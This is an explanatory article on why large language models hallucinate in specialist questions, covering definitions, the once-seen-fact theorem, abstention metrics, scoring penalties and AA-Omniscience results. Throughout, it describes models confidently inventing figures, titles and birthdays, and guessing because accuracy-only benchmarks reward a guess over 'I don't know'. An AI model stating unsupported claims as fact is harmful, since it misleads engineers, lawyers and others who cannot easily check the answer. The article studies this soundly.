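# Hallucination in specialist question answering by large language models, and what it does to user trust

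## What counts as a hallucinated answer, and how a model comes to write one

A large language model is a program that continues text, and companies offer it to the public as a service that answers questions. When a model answers with a plausible statement that is false or unsupported, researchers commonly call it a hallucination. The term comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there.

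Suppose a fuel engineer asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, the heat that a given weight of the fuel releases when it burns, in million Btu (British thermal units) per short ton and to one decimal place. The correct figure is 24.8. The answer "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is wrong, but it has the right unit, the right number of decimals and a believable size. An engineer who ordered fuel based on it would buy about 11 percent too little. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions that only an expert in the field would be able to answer, uses this question to illustrate its grading. The answer "25" is graded "partially correct" because it is accurate but too coarse, and a reply that admits uncertainty about the exact value counts as no attempt.

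### How the sentence gets written

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; the name DEEPSEEK can break into D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

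The model writes the answer about coke in this way, from left to right. After "the heating value of coal coke is", a number is very likely to come next, and then a unit. If the training text repeated the correct figure, 24.8, often enough, that figure gets most of the probability. If it did not, the probability spreads over many figures of about the right size, and the software still picks one, so the reader sees the same kind of sentence in both cases.

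A model can give a different wrong answer each time it is asked the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to that paper, points out that the text carries no labels for true and false. Spelling and matching brackets follow patterns that millions of sentences repeat, so large models rarely get them wrong. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so no amount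 of other text helps to predict it. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday. They expect errors on facts that the training text mentions only once, and prove a lower limit on those errors.

Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, collect people's preferences between its outputs, and apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who choose between outputs in this way. Post-training removes some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it can also distort the model's probabilities. According to results that Kalai and colleagues reprint, the probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions closely matched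 its success rate before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

Some post-training does check facts. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gives a model one point for an answer that matches a reference and takes one away otherwise. But that comparison happens during training, on training questions. When the engineer later asks about coke, the model runs the same calculation whether the figure it produces is right or wrong, and no step compares the figure with a fuel table unless someone has attached a search tool or a checking program.

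### False to the world, or false to a document

A model answers closed-book when it relies on its training alone, as it does if it gives the figure for coke without a search engine. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents, such as a fuel table, and the model answers from them, for instance by copying the table's entry for coke.

A closed-book answer can contradict the facts, while an answer written from a document can also contradict the document or add things that it does not contain. Researchers call the first kind of error a failure of factuality and the second a failure of faithfulness. Faithfulness is the older concern. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the term "hallucination" came into use in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summaries then applied it to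 any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The model names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be correct, but it counts as a hallucination because the reference text does not give it.

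The two standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same answer. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It responds that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct.

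Many papers divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but inconsistent definitions of "extrinsic" add to the confusion. Alansari and Luqman define an extrinsic hallucination as a statement that the source cannot confirm, though it may be true. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define it in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* as a statement that is factually wrong about the world.

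Liu and colleagues propose that every test should specify what determines whether a claim is true, how much of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. An answer is hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. A claim that the rules cannot settle is labelled "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination. This makes the term clearer, but the definition does not fit easily with the one used in research on summarization, where an unsupported detail counts as a hallucination because the document cannot confirm it. The two definitions agree only if the rules treat everything missing from the document as false.

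### One answer under four definitions

Researchers define hallucination in different ways. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood. Yona and colleagues define it as a confident error, "incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification". They consider a wrong answer that expresses appropriate doubt to be only a hypothesis offered for consideration. OpenAI's page uses both definitions. In research on summarization, a hallucination is a claim that the source text does not support.

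*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026), a set of 200 questions on electric power systems, uses the broadest definition of hallucination. It counts any incorrect engineering conclusion as a "hallucination-related failure", including a computed operating value more than 2 percent off, an overlooked overload, and even a refusal to answer a question that the model had enough information to answer, although such a refusal may contain no false statement. Chowdhury, Rahman and Li state that their scores do not identify what caused an individual error.

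Suppose the engineer now attaches a supplier's data sheet that misprints the heating value of coke as 28.0, and the model answers, "It is probably about 28.0 million Btu per short ton, but check a reference table."

| Definition | Is it a hallucination? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | Yes, if the grader takes the number as the claim | The true value is 24.8 |
| Confident error (Yona and colleagues) | No, if the hedge reflects real uncertainty in the model | "Probably" and the advice to check mark the doubt |
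| Unsupported by its source (Alansari and Luqman) | No | The data sheet says 28.0 |
| Any wrong conclusion (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Yes | 28.0 is 13 percent too high |

If the model had written just "24.8", it would have been right about coke but unfaithful to the data sheet. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless readers know which kind of error the researchers counted.

Grading also introduces some errors. Many tests mark an answer right only if it matches an entry on a list of accepted answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn that a valid answer can fail to match because the list omits it.

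### Declining to answer

A model can avoid a false statement by abstaining, which means declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or asking for the missing information. In one PS-HalluBench question, a lossless power line has voltage magnitudes of 1.00 and 1.01 at its two ends, and the model is asked which way the active power flows. The direction depends on the phase angles, which aren't given, so a good response is to ask for them.

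When a model can decline to answer, evaluating it requires two measures. Coverage is the share of questions it attempts, and selective risk is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. With *C* right answers and *E* wrong ones on *N* questions, Terven and colleagues write coverage as (*C* + *E*)/*N* and selective risk as *E*/(*C* + *E*). A model that attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those wrong has a coverage of 50 percent and a selective risk of 20 percent.

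OpenAI's results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much a hallucination rate depends on its denominator. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent of the questions correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older o4-mini was right on 24 percent, wrong on 75 percent and abstained on 1 percent. (OpenAI's page does not specify whether the models could search, though accuracy this low suggests closed-book answering.) Selective risk, the share of attempted questions answered wrongly, was 54 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which attempted fewer than half the questions, and 76 percent for o4-mini. Jackson and colleagues instead divide wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not get fully right, which gives hallucination rates of 33 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99 percent for o4-mini.

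None of these numbers alone shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5 percent of questions, 99 percent of them correctly, with one that answers 80 percent, 90 percent of them correctly. The first gives a wrong answer to 0.05 percent of all questions and the second to 8 percent. But even abstaining at random lowers the count of wrong answers, and the second model might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison therefore holds coverage fixed.

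The trade-off between giving more right answers and giving fewer wrong ones persists in recent models. In closed-book tests on the public part of AA-Omniscience, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was 11 percent more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but had a 6 percent higher hallucination rate. Anthropic describes a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

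### Confidence scores, and what they can hide

To abstain well, a system needs some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. Calibration and discrimination are two separate qualities of a good signal. A signal is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the results, so that 60 percent of the answers given a confidence of 0.6 are right. It discriminates well if it scores right answers above wrong ones, for example by giving the correct answer, 24.8, a higher score than the incorrect answer, 28.0.

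The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half. A signal no better than guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.0.

Imagine ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three different signals that score them.

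| Signal | Scores of the six right answers | Scores of the four wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.6 | all 0.6 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | four at 0.8, two at 0.4 | one at 0.8, three at 0.4 | Yes | 0.71 |
| C | all 0.95 | all 0.90 | No | 1.00 |

Yona and colleagues use the case of Signal A to make the point. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.60, and 60 percent of the answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help find the four wrong ones. Signal C is badly overconfident, since every answer at 0.90 is wrong, but a cutoff at 0.92 would remove all four errors and keep all six right answers.

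Signal B is closer to what real systems offer. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. If a system released only the answers scored at 0.8, its selective risk would fall from 40 to 20 percent, but it would withhold two of its six right answers and still release one wrong one. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

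### Why specialists are exposed

Specialist questions tend to be about things that the training text rarely covers. Heating values for coke, for example, appear in far fewer places than Einstein's birthday. Specialist answers also have to be exact. An engineer wants a figure to one decimal place and a lawyer wants a section number, so a model with only a rough basis for an answer still produces something precise. Kalai and colleagues describe similar bluffing in exams, where a student writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

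Fluent prose then makes the error hard to notice. Alansari and Luqman note that early language models often produced obvious nonsense, so their mistakes were easy to catch, while current models make mistakes in well-formed, relevant prose. In a technical field, that prose uses the correct units and terminology, which readers ordinarily take as signs that the writer knows the subject. A search tool helps, but only with a good query, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand a field's context and acronyms to search it efficiently.

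The person asking often can't easily check the answer. To confirm a heating value, an engineer has to find the table that asking the model was supposed to save them from looking up. Calculations are harder to check. Chowdhury and colleagues had two authors independently prepare the answer to each of their 200 questions and compare results, and they wrote dedicated solvers for the numerical problems. Someone with a single question and a deadline will seldom do that.

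## Why training leaves models guessing

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web, and all three gave wrong titles. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave another title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. Kalai's dissertation was "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", which he finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues describe a similar trial in which one chatbot gave three different wrong titles.

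Each invented title would be plausible for a researcher in Kalai's field. Kalai and colleagues explain such plausible but false answers in two steps. First, they prove mathematically that pretraining makes a model likely to produce them even if the training text contains no mistakes. Second, they argue that later training does not stop the guessing because developers compare models on tests that reward a guess over "I don't know". The evidence for this second step, which is an argument about incentives, is weaker.

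### Writing an answer and judging one

Kalai and colleagues' proof compares writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. It shows that a pretrained model that is bad at judging must also be bad at answering. The comparison is useful because statisticians have studied errors in yes-or-no classification for decades and know what causes them.

Every plausible answer to a question belongs to either the set of valid answers, *V*, or the set of errors, *E*. For a question about someone's birthday, answered in a fixed date format, *V* contains the true date and "I don't know", and *E* contains the other 364 dates. The model assigns each answer a probability, and its error rate, *err*, is the total probability it assigns to *E*.

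The judging task has a test of its own. Half the items are valid answers, sampled as they occur in the training text, and half are random picks from *E*. To use the language model as a judge, set a cutoff at 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. The judge labels an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above the cutoff, and invalid otherwise. If *err*ᵢᵢᵥ (for "is it valid") is the share of items that the judge mislabels, then

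*err* ≥ 2 × *err*ᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model also makes errors when it writes. If the judge labels a false answer valid, the model gives that answer a probability above 1/|*E*| when writing. The same answer makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If the judge labels a true answer invalid, the model gives too little probability to something in the training text. The missing probability goes to other answers, and most of the other low-probability answers are false.

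The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For a question about someone's birthday, it is 2/364, or about 0.5 percent. For a true-or-false question, it is so large that the inequality guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the cutoff and those answers' share of the training text. This is a narrower sense of calibration than the match between stated confidence and correct answers. Pretraining tends to close the gap because, if the model gave those answers too much probability overall, training could easily improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities down by the same factor.

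A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge classifies every date as invalid. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test, so the judge's error rate is 0.5. No answer is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives the model a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

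### Facts that the training text mentions once

A real model knows some birthdays and not others. Kalai and colleagues call facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, "arbitrary facts". To estimate how often a model will encounter a birthday it has never seen, they use a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the statements in a sample concern a person the sample mentions only once, then about 20 percent of further statements will concern people it doesn't mention at all. The errors that the theory predicts come from these missing facts.

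Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the text's only mention of that person's birthday. The once-seen share is then 20 percent. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about one question in five will concern a birthday that is not in the text. On those questions, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates and nearly always gives a wrong one, so its overall hallucination rate is about 20 percent.

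The once-seen share is measured against the total number of statements rather than the number of different facts. If the text covered 10,000 different birthdays, 2,000 of them once and 8,000 of them five times each, it would contain 42,000 statements, and the once-seen share would be 2,000 out of 42,000, or about 4.8 percent.

The exact theorem subtracts some further terms. With *sr* for the once-seen share and *N* for the number of statements, it holds with at least 99 percent probability that

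*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

At *N* = 10,000 the third term is about 0.90, more than the once-seen share, so the theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate and the example only illustrates the reasoning. With 100 million statements and the same 20 percent share, that term shrinks to about 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate on at least 18 percent of questions. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the once-seen share, so this minimum could not be much higher.

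The theorem matters for facts with a single source, and Kalai and colleagues mention obituaries and the notes of town meetings. It does not help predict errors about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in any large training text and which models rarely get wrong. Many specialist facts have a single source. The pressure rating of a valve may appear only in one plant's manual, and the date of a procedural order may appear only in one court's file. Others, such as the boiling point of a common solvent, appear in hundreds of tables. Kalai and colleagues did not measure what share of legal or engineering facts appear only once in training text, so the theory suggests which questions are risky but does not give an error rate for either field.

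Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and any false record a model generated counted as a hallucination. As the once-seen share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The hallucination rate can stay below the once-seen share because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

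Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models, training them further on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when the once-seen share was lower. The researchers then deliberately made one model, T5-Small, overconfident by repeating 5 percent of its examples ten times late in training. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 percent, while its accuracy when prompted for a fact stayed about the same. This fits the theorem, since a larger δ permits a lower error rate. But late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent.

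These results support the direction of the effect, but they are weak evidence of how strong it is in current models, which are far larger than those tested. Miao and Kearns declined to fit exact coefficients because the values varied so much between models. The check is also not fully independent. PNAS, which published it, lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match the initials and affiliations of two of the theory's authors.

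### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several other proofs have led people to conclude that language models will always hallucinate. The closest to this one is in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which first connected hallucination to the once-seen share. That proof does not include prompts or let the model abstain, and it depends on assumptions about how facts are distributed. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that without one of these assumptions, the limit becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out.

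*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims much more broadly that any model a computer can run will sometimes hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. The proof uses a diagonal argument. Given a list of models, one can define a task whose correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's output, whose correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list then fails at least once. The paper defines a hallucination as any output other than the correct answer, so "I don't know" usually counts as one.

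That result doesn't explain why a chatbot invents a dissertation title. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli acknowledge that it doesn't account for hallucinations on problems a model can compute, and looking up a title is one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that failures on some inputs can still be extremely rare, and that this kind of inevitability can't explain the problems people meet in practice. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the proof more practical weight, concluding that developers should manage hallucination with retrieval and human checks because models cannot eliminate it on their own.

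Kalai and colleagues report that Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) proved a trade-off for broad classes of languages: a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

A model can avoid errors by accepting the second outcome. Kalai and colleagues describe one built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what these cover, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of little use for conversation.

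The inequality allows this because of δ. In the example of the unknown birthday, if the training text always gives a date, a model that always answers "I don't know" puts all its probability on a reply that the text never contains, so δ is 1. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate then falls below zero and no longer rules anything out. Such a model predicts the training text badly, but it can still report its confidence accurately, because δ measures only how closely its output matches that text.

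Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text does not solve the problem, and the theorem covers text that contains many such replies. The people who wrote the text abstained when they lacked a fact. A model that imitates them learns how often people abstain on a topic, not when it lacks information itself. Developers have to use post-training to teach it to recognize that.

### How scoring rewards a guess

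Developers have not trained models to abstain more often, and Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so it gains 1/365 of a point on average and loses nothing if it is wrong. Searching the web does not change this, since a guess still scores better on average than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

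Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

They propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model the penalty in advance. Let *t* be the confidence that a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is

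*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. One that is 70 percent sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The expected scores for three levels of confidence show how the best choice changes with the penalty:

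| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Several national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers, as does the specialist test AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every prominent ranking still rewards guessing. The penalty works as intended only if a model can estimate its chance of being right fairly well, and some researchers conjecture that models cannot fully tell their correct answers from their wrong ones.

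### What the 2026 version added

The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) keep the limits on pretraining errors and add experiments on the scoring argument. They also correct the penalty for *t* = 0.75, which the 2025 version gave as 2 although its formula gives 3.

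Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Their main experiment used 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA and four models with default settings; they mention no search tool. They first asked the questions without saying how they would score the answers, then repeated the test with the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly, with no penalty for errors.

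| Model | Rule not stated, without check | Rule not stated, with check | Rule stated, without check | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 50% | 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 46% | 47% |

When the prompt did not state the scoring rule, having a model abstain if its two answers disagreed reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this check. With a one-point penalty for errors, the check raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, the check also slightly improved accuracy. That gain is less striking because Kalai and colleagues changed the method for this case, having the model choose the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of abstaining.

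A second comparison shows how strongly instructions affect abstention. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini again abstained on most SimpleQA questions and was right on 16.0 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the older o4-mini. When the prompt asked for a best guess and set no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. It was then right on 21.8 percent, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2 percent, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining. However, its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent.

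Stating a penalty did not make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four models in the main experiment scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by always answering "I don't know".

These experiments show that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad. They do not show that such scores caused the models to guess, because Kalai and colleagues tested only finished models. Training models under different scoring rules would be a more direct test, and OpenAI, which employs or has employed three of the four authors, is one of the few organizations able to do this with a large model. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test that leaves this unstated is closer to ordinary use.

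### Causes that the theory leaves out

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, but real training text contains many, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise error rates above the theorem's minimum. Post-training is less likely to correct an error from an obscure technical manual than a common misconception, because few of the people who rate a model's answers would notice the manual's error.

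Fine-tuning can add to the problem when it introduces unfamiliar facts. As Kalai and colleagues summarize, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. One plausible explanation is that each such example rewards the model for stating something its earlier training gave it no basis for, and that the model learns to do the same for other questions. This matters for a law firm or an energy company adapting a general model to its field, because its documents are full of facts that were not in the model's earlier training.

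Some errors occur because a model represents a problem badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". The correct answer is 1. Counting the letters requires no outside knowledge, but the model receives the word as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

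The 2026 version of the paper extends this explanation to references. Authors list their publications on websites and CVs, and other people cite them, so few references should appear only once in the training text. Yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues note that this is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. A model may therefore answer inaccurately even when few of the relevant facts appear only once in its training text. This matters for lawyers in particular, who depend on references that many documents repeat.

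A model can also have the relevant fact and fail to use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that describe a scientist and ask which of two similar people fits. Most of the description suits both, but one fact rules out one of them. In one of their illustrations, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the fact that rules out Einstein is that the scientist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may still choose Einstein because so much text links him to relativity.

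Hu and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families in eight configurations, with search and other tools turned off. When the prompt gave only the candidates' names, the share of wrong choices ranged from 2.50 to 37.23 percent. The researchers also asked the models about the decisive facts separately, and many errors remained even where the model got those facts right. The questions are deliberately confusing, so the rates do not predict how often a model errs in ordinary use.

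Hu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why a model favors the more common of two associations, but their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between them. The test results are better evidence than the proof. They suggest that a model could correctly answer a specialist's question about a rule and still fail to apply that rule to a case it covers.

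## Specialist questions with a penalty for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, the test with the question about coal coke, deducts a point for every wrong answer, much as Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released the test in November 2025. Models must answer without consulting outside sources.

Jackson and colleagues produced the 6,000 questions with an automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent takes facts from authoritative publications, turns each into a question with one short answer, and then revises or discards questions that are ambiguous or depend on one particular document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for the 2020 Privy Council case. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many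 laboratories to keep the set difficult.

The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: law; health; business; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. In most domains the agent avoids asking for details such as page numbers, but in law it may ask for particular sections or provisions because lawyers need to know them.

The prompt includes an instruction to give only the answer and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state the penalty. A second language model compares the answer with the reference and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One example in the grading instructions is a question about which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The reference answer is Faulkner County, so "Polk County" is incorrect.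 Another example is an answer that admits ignorance of who proposed a thought experiment but names Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. It counts as not attempted, although Ginet is right.

### Two models with the same accuracy

With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, Jackson and colleagues define two measures:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

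Hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100. Because a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent sure. Unlike selective risk, the hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator.

Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses at nearly everything else, and the other usually abstains.

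| | Guessing model | Abstaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 54 | 15 |
| Not attempted | 6 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Omniscience Index | −14 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 90% (54/60) | 25% (15/60) |
| Selective risk | 57% (54/94) | 27% (15/55) |

A ranking by accuracy would put the two level, yet more than half of the first model's answers are false.

A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the original paper. The model that declined most often still attempted 42 percent of the questions.

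### Which models led in which fields

Only three of those 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it answered only 36 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39 percent correctly but had hallucination rates of 81 and 64 percent, respectively. Among models with published weights, larger ones tended to answer more questions correctly, but they did not consistently hallucinate less.

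Claude 4.1 Opus also led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in the combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came seventh in that combined domain but sixteenth overall. A law firm and an engineering company could reasonably choose different models. Jackson and colleagues scaled the scores separately within each domain, so the comparison does not show whether law is harder for models than engineering.

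### Knowing more or abstaining more

Scores rose quickly over the following year. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so its results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

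Because the index equals accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, any two of the three published measures give the third. In the table, "≈" marks figures calculated this way or from a reported difference between models.

| Model | Date and version | Index | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025, v1 | 4.8 | 36% | ≈49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025, v1 | 13 | ≈53% | 88% |
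| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026, v1 | 33 | 55% | ≈49% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026, v1 | 20 | 57% | ≈86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026, v1 | 44 | ≈63% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Late 2026, v1.1 | 46 | 68% | ≈69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026, v1.1 | 54 | ≈59% | 11% |

The first big gain came from greater knowledge. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader on accuracy. But on most of the questions it did not get right, it still gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

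Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro by giving fewer wrong answers rather than more correct ones. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis scored it 33 on the index, compared with 16 for Gemini 3 Pro. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 55 and 56 percent respectively, but the newer model gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, down from about 40. GPT-5.5 set a new high for accuracy that spring, at 57 percent, yet Artificial Analysis scored it only 20 on the index because it guessed so often.

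OpenAI's next large gain came mostly from fewer errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on September 9 that GPT-6 Astra was 4 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol and had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, compared with Sol's 92 percent. On the original test by Jackson and colleagues, Astra had an index of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. These figures imply that Astra's index was about 23 points higher than Sol's, with 4 points from more right answers and 19 from fewer wrong ones.

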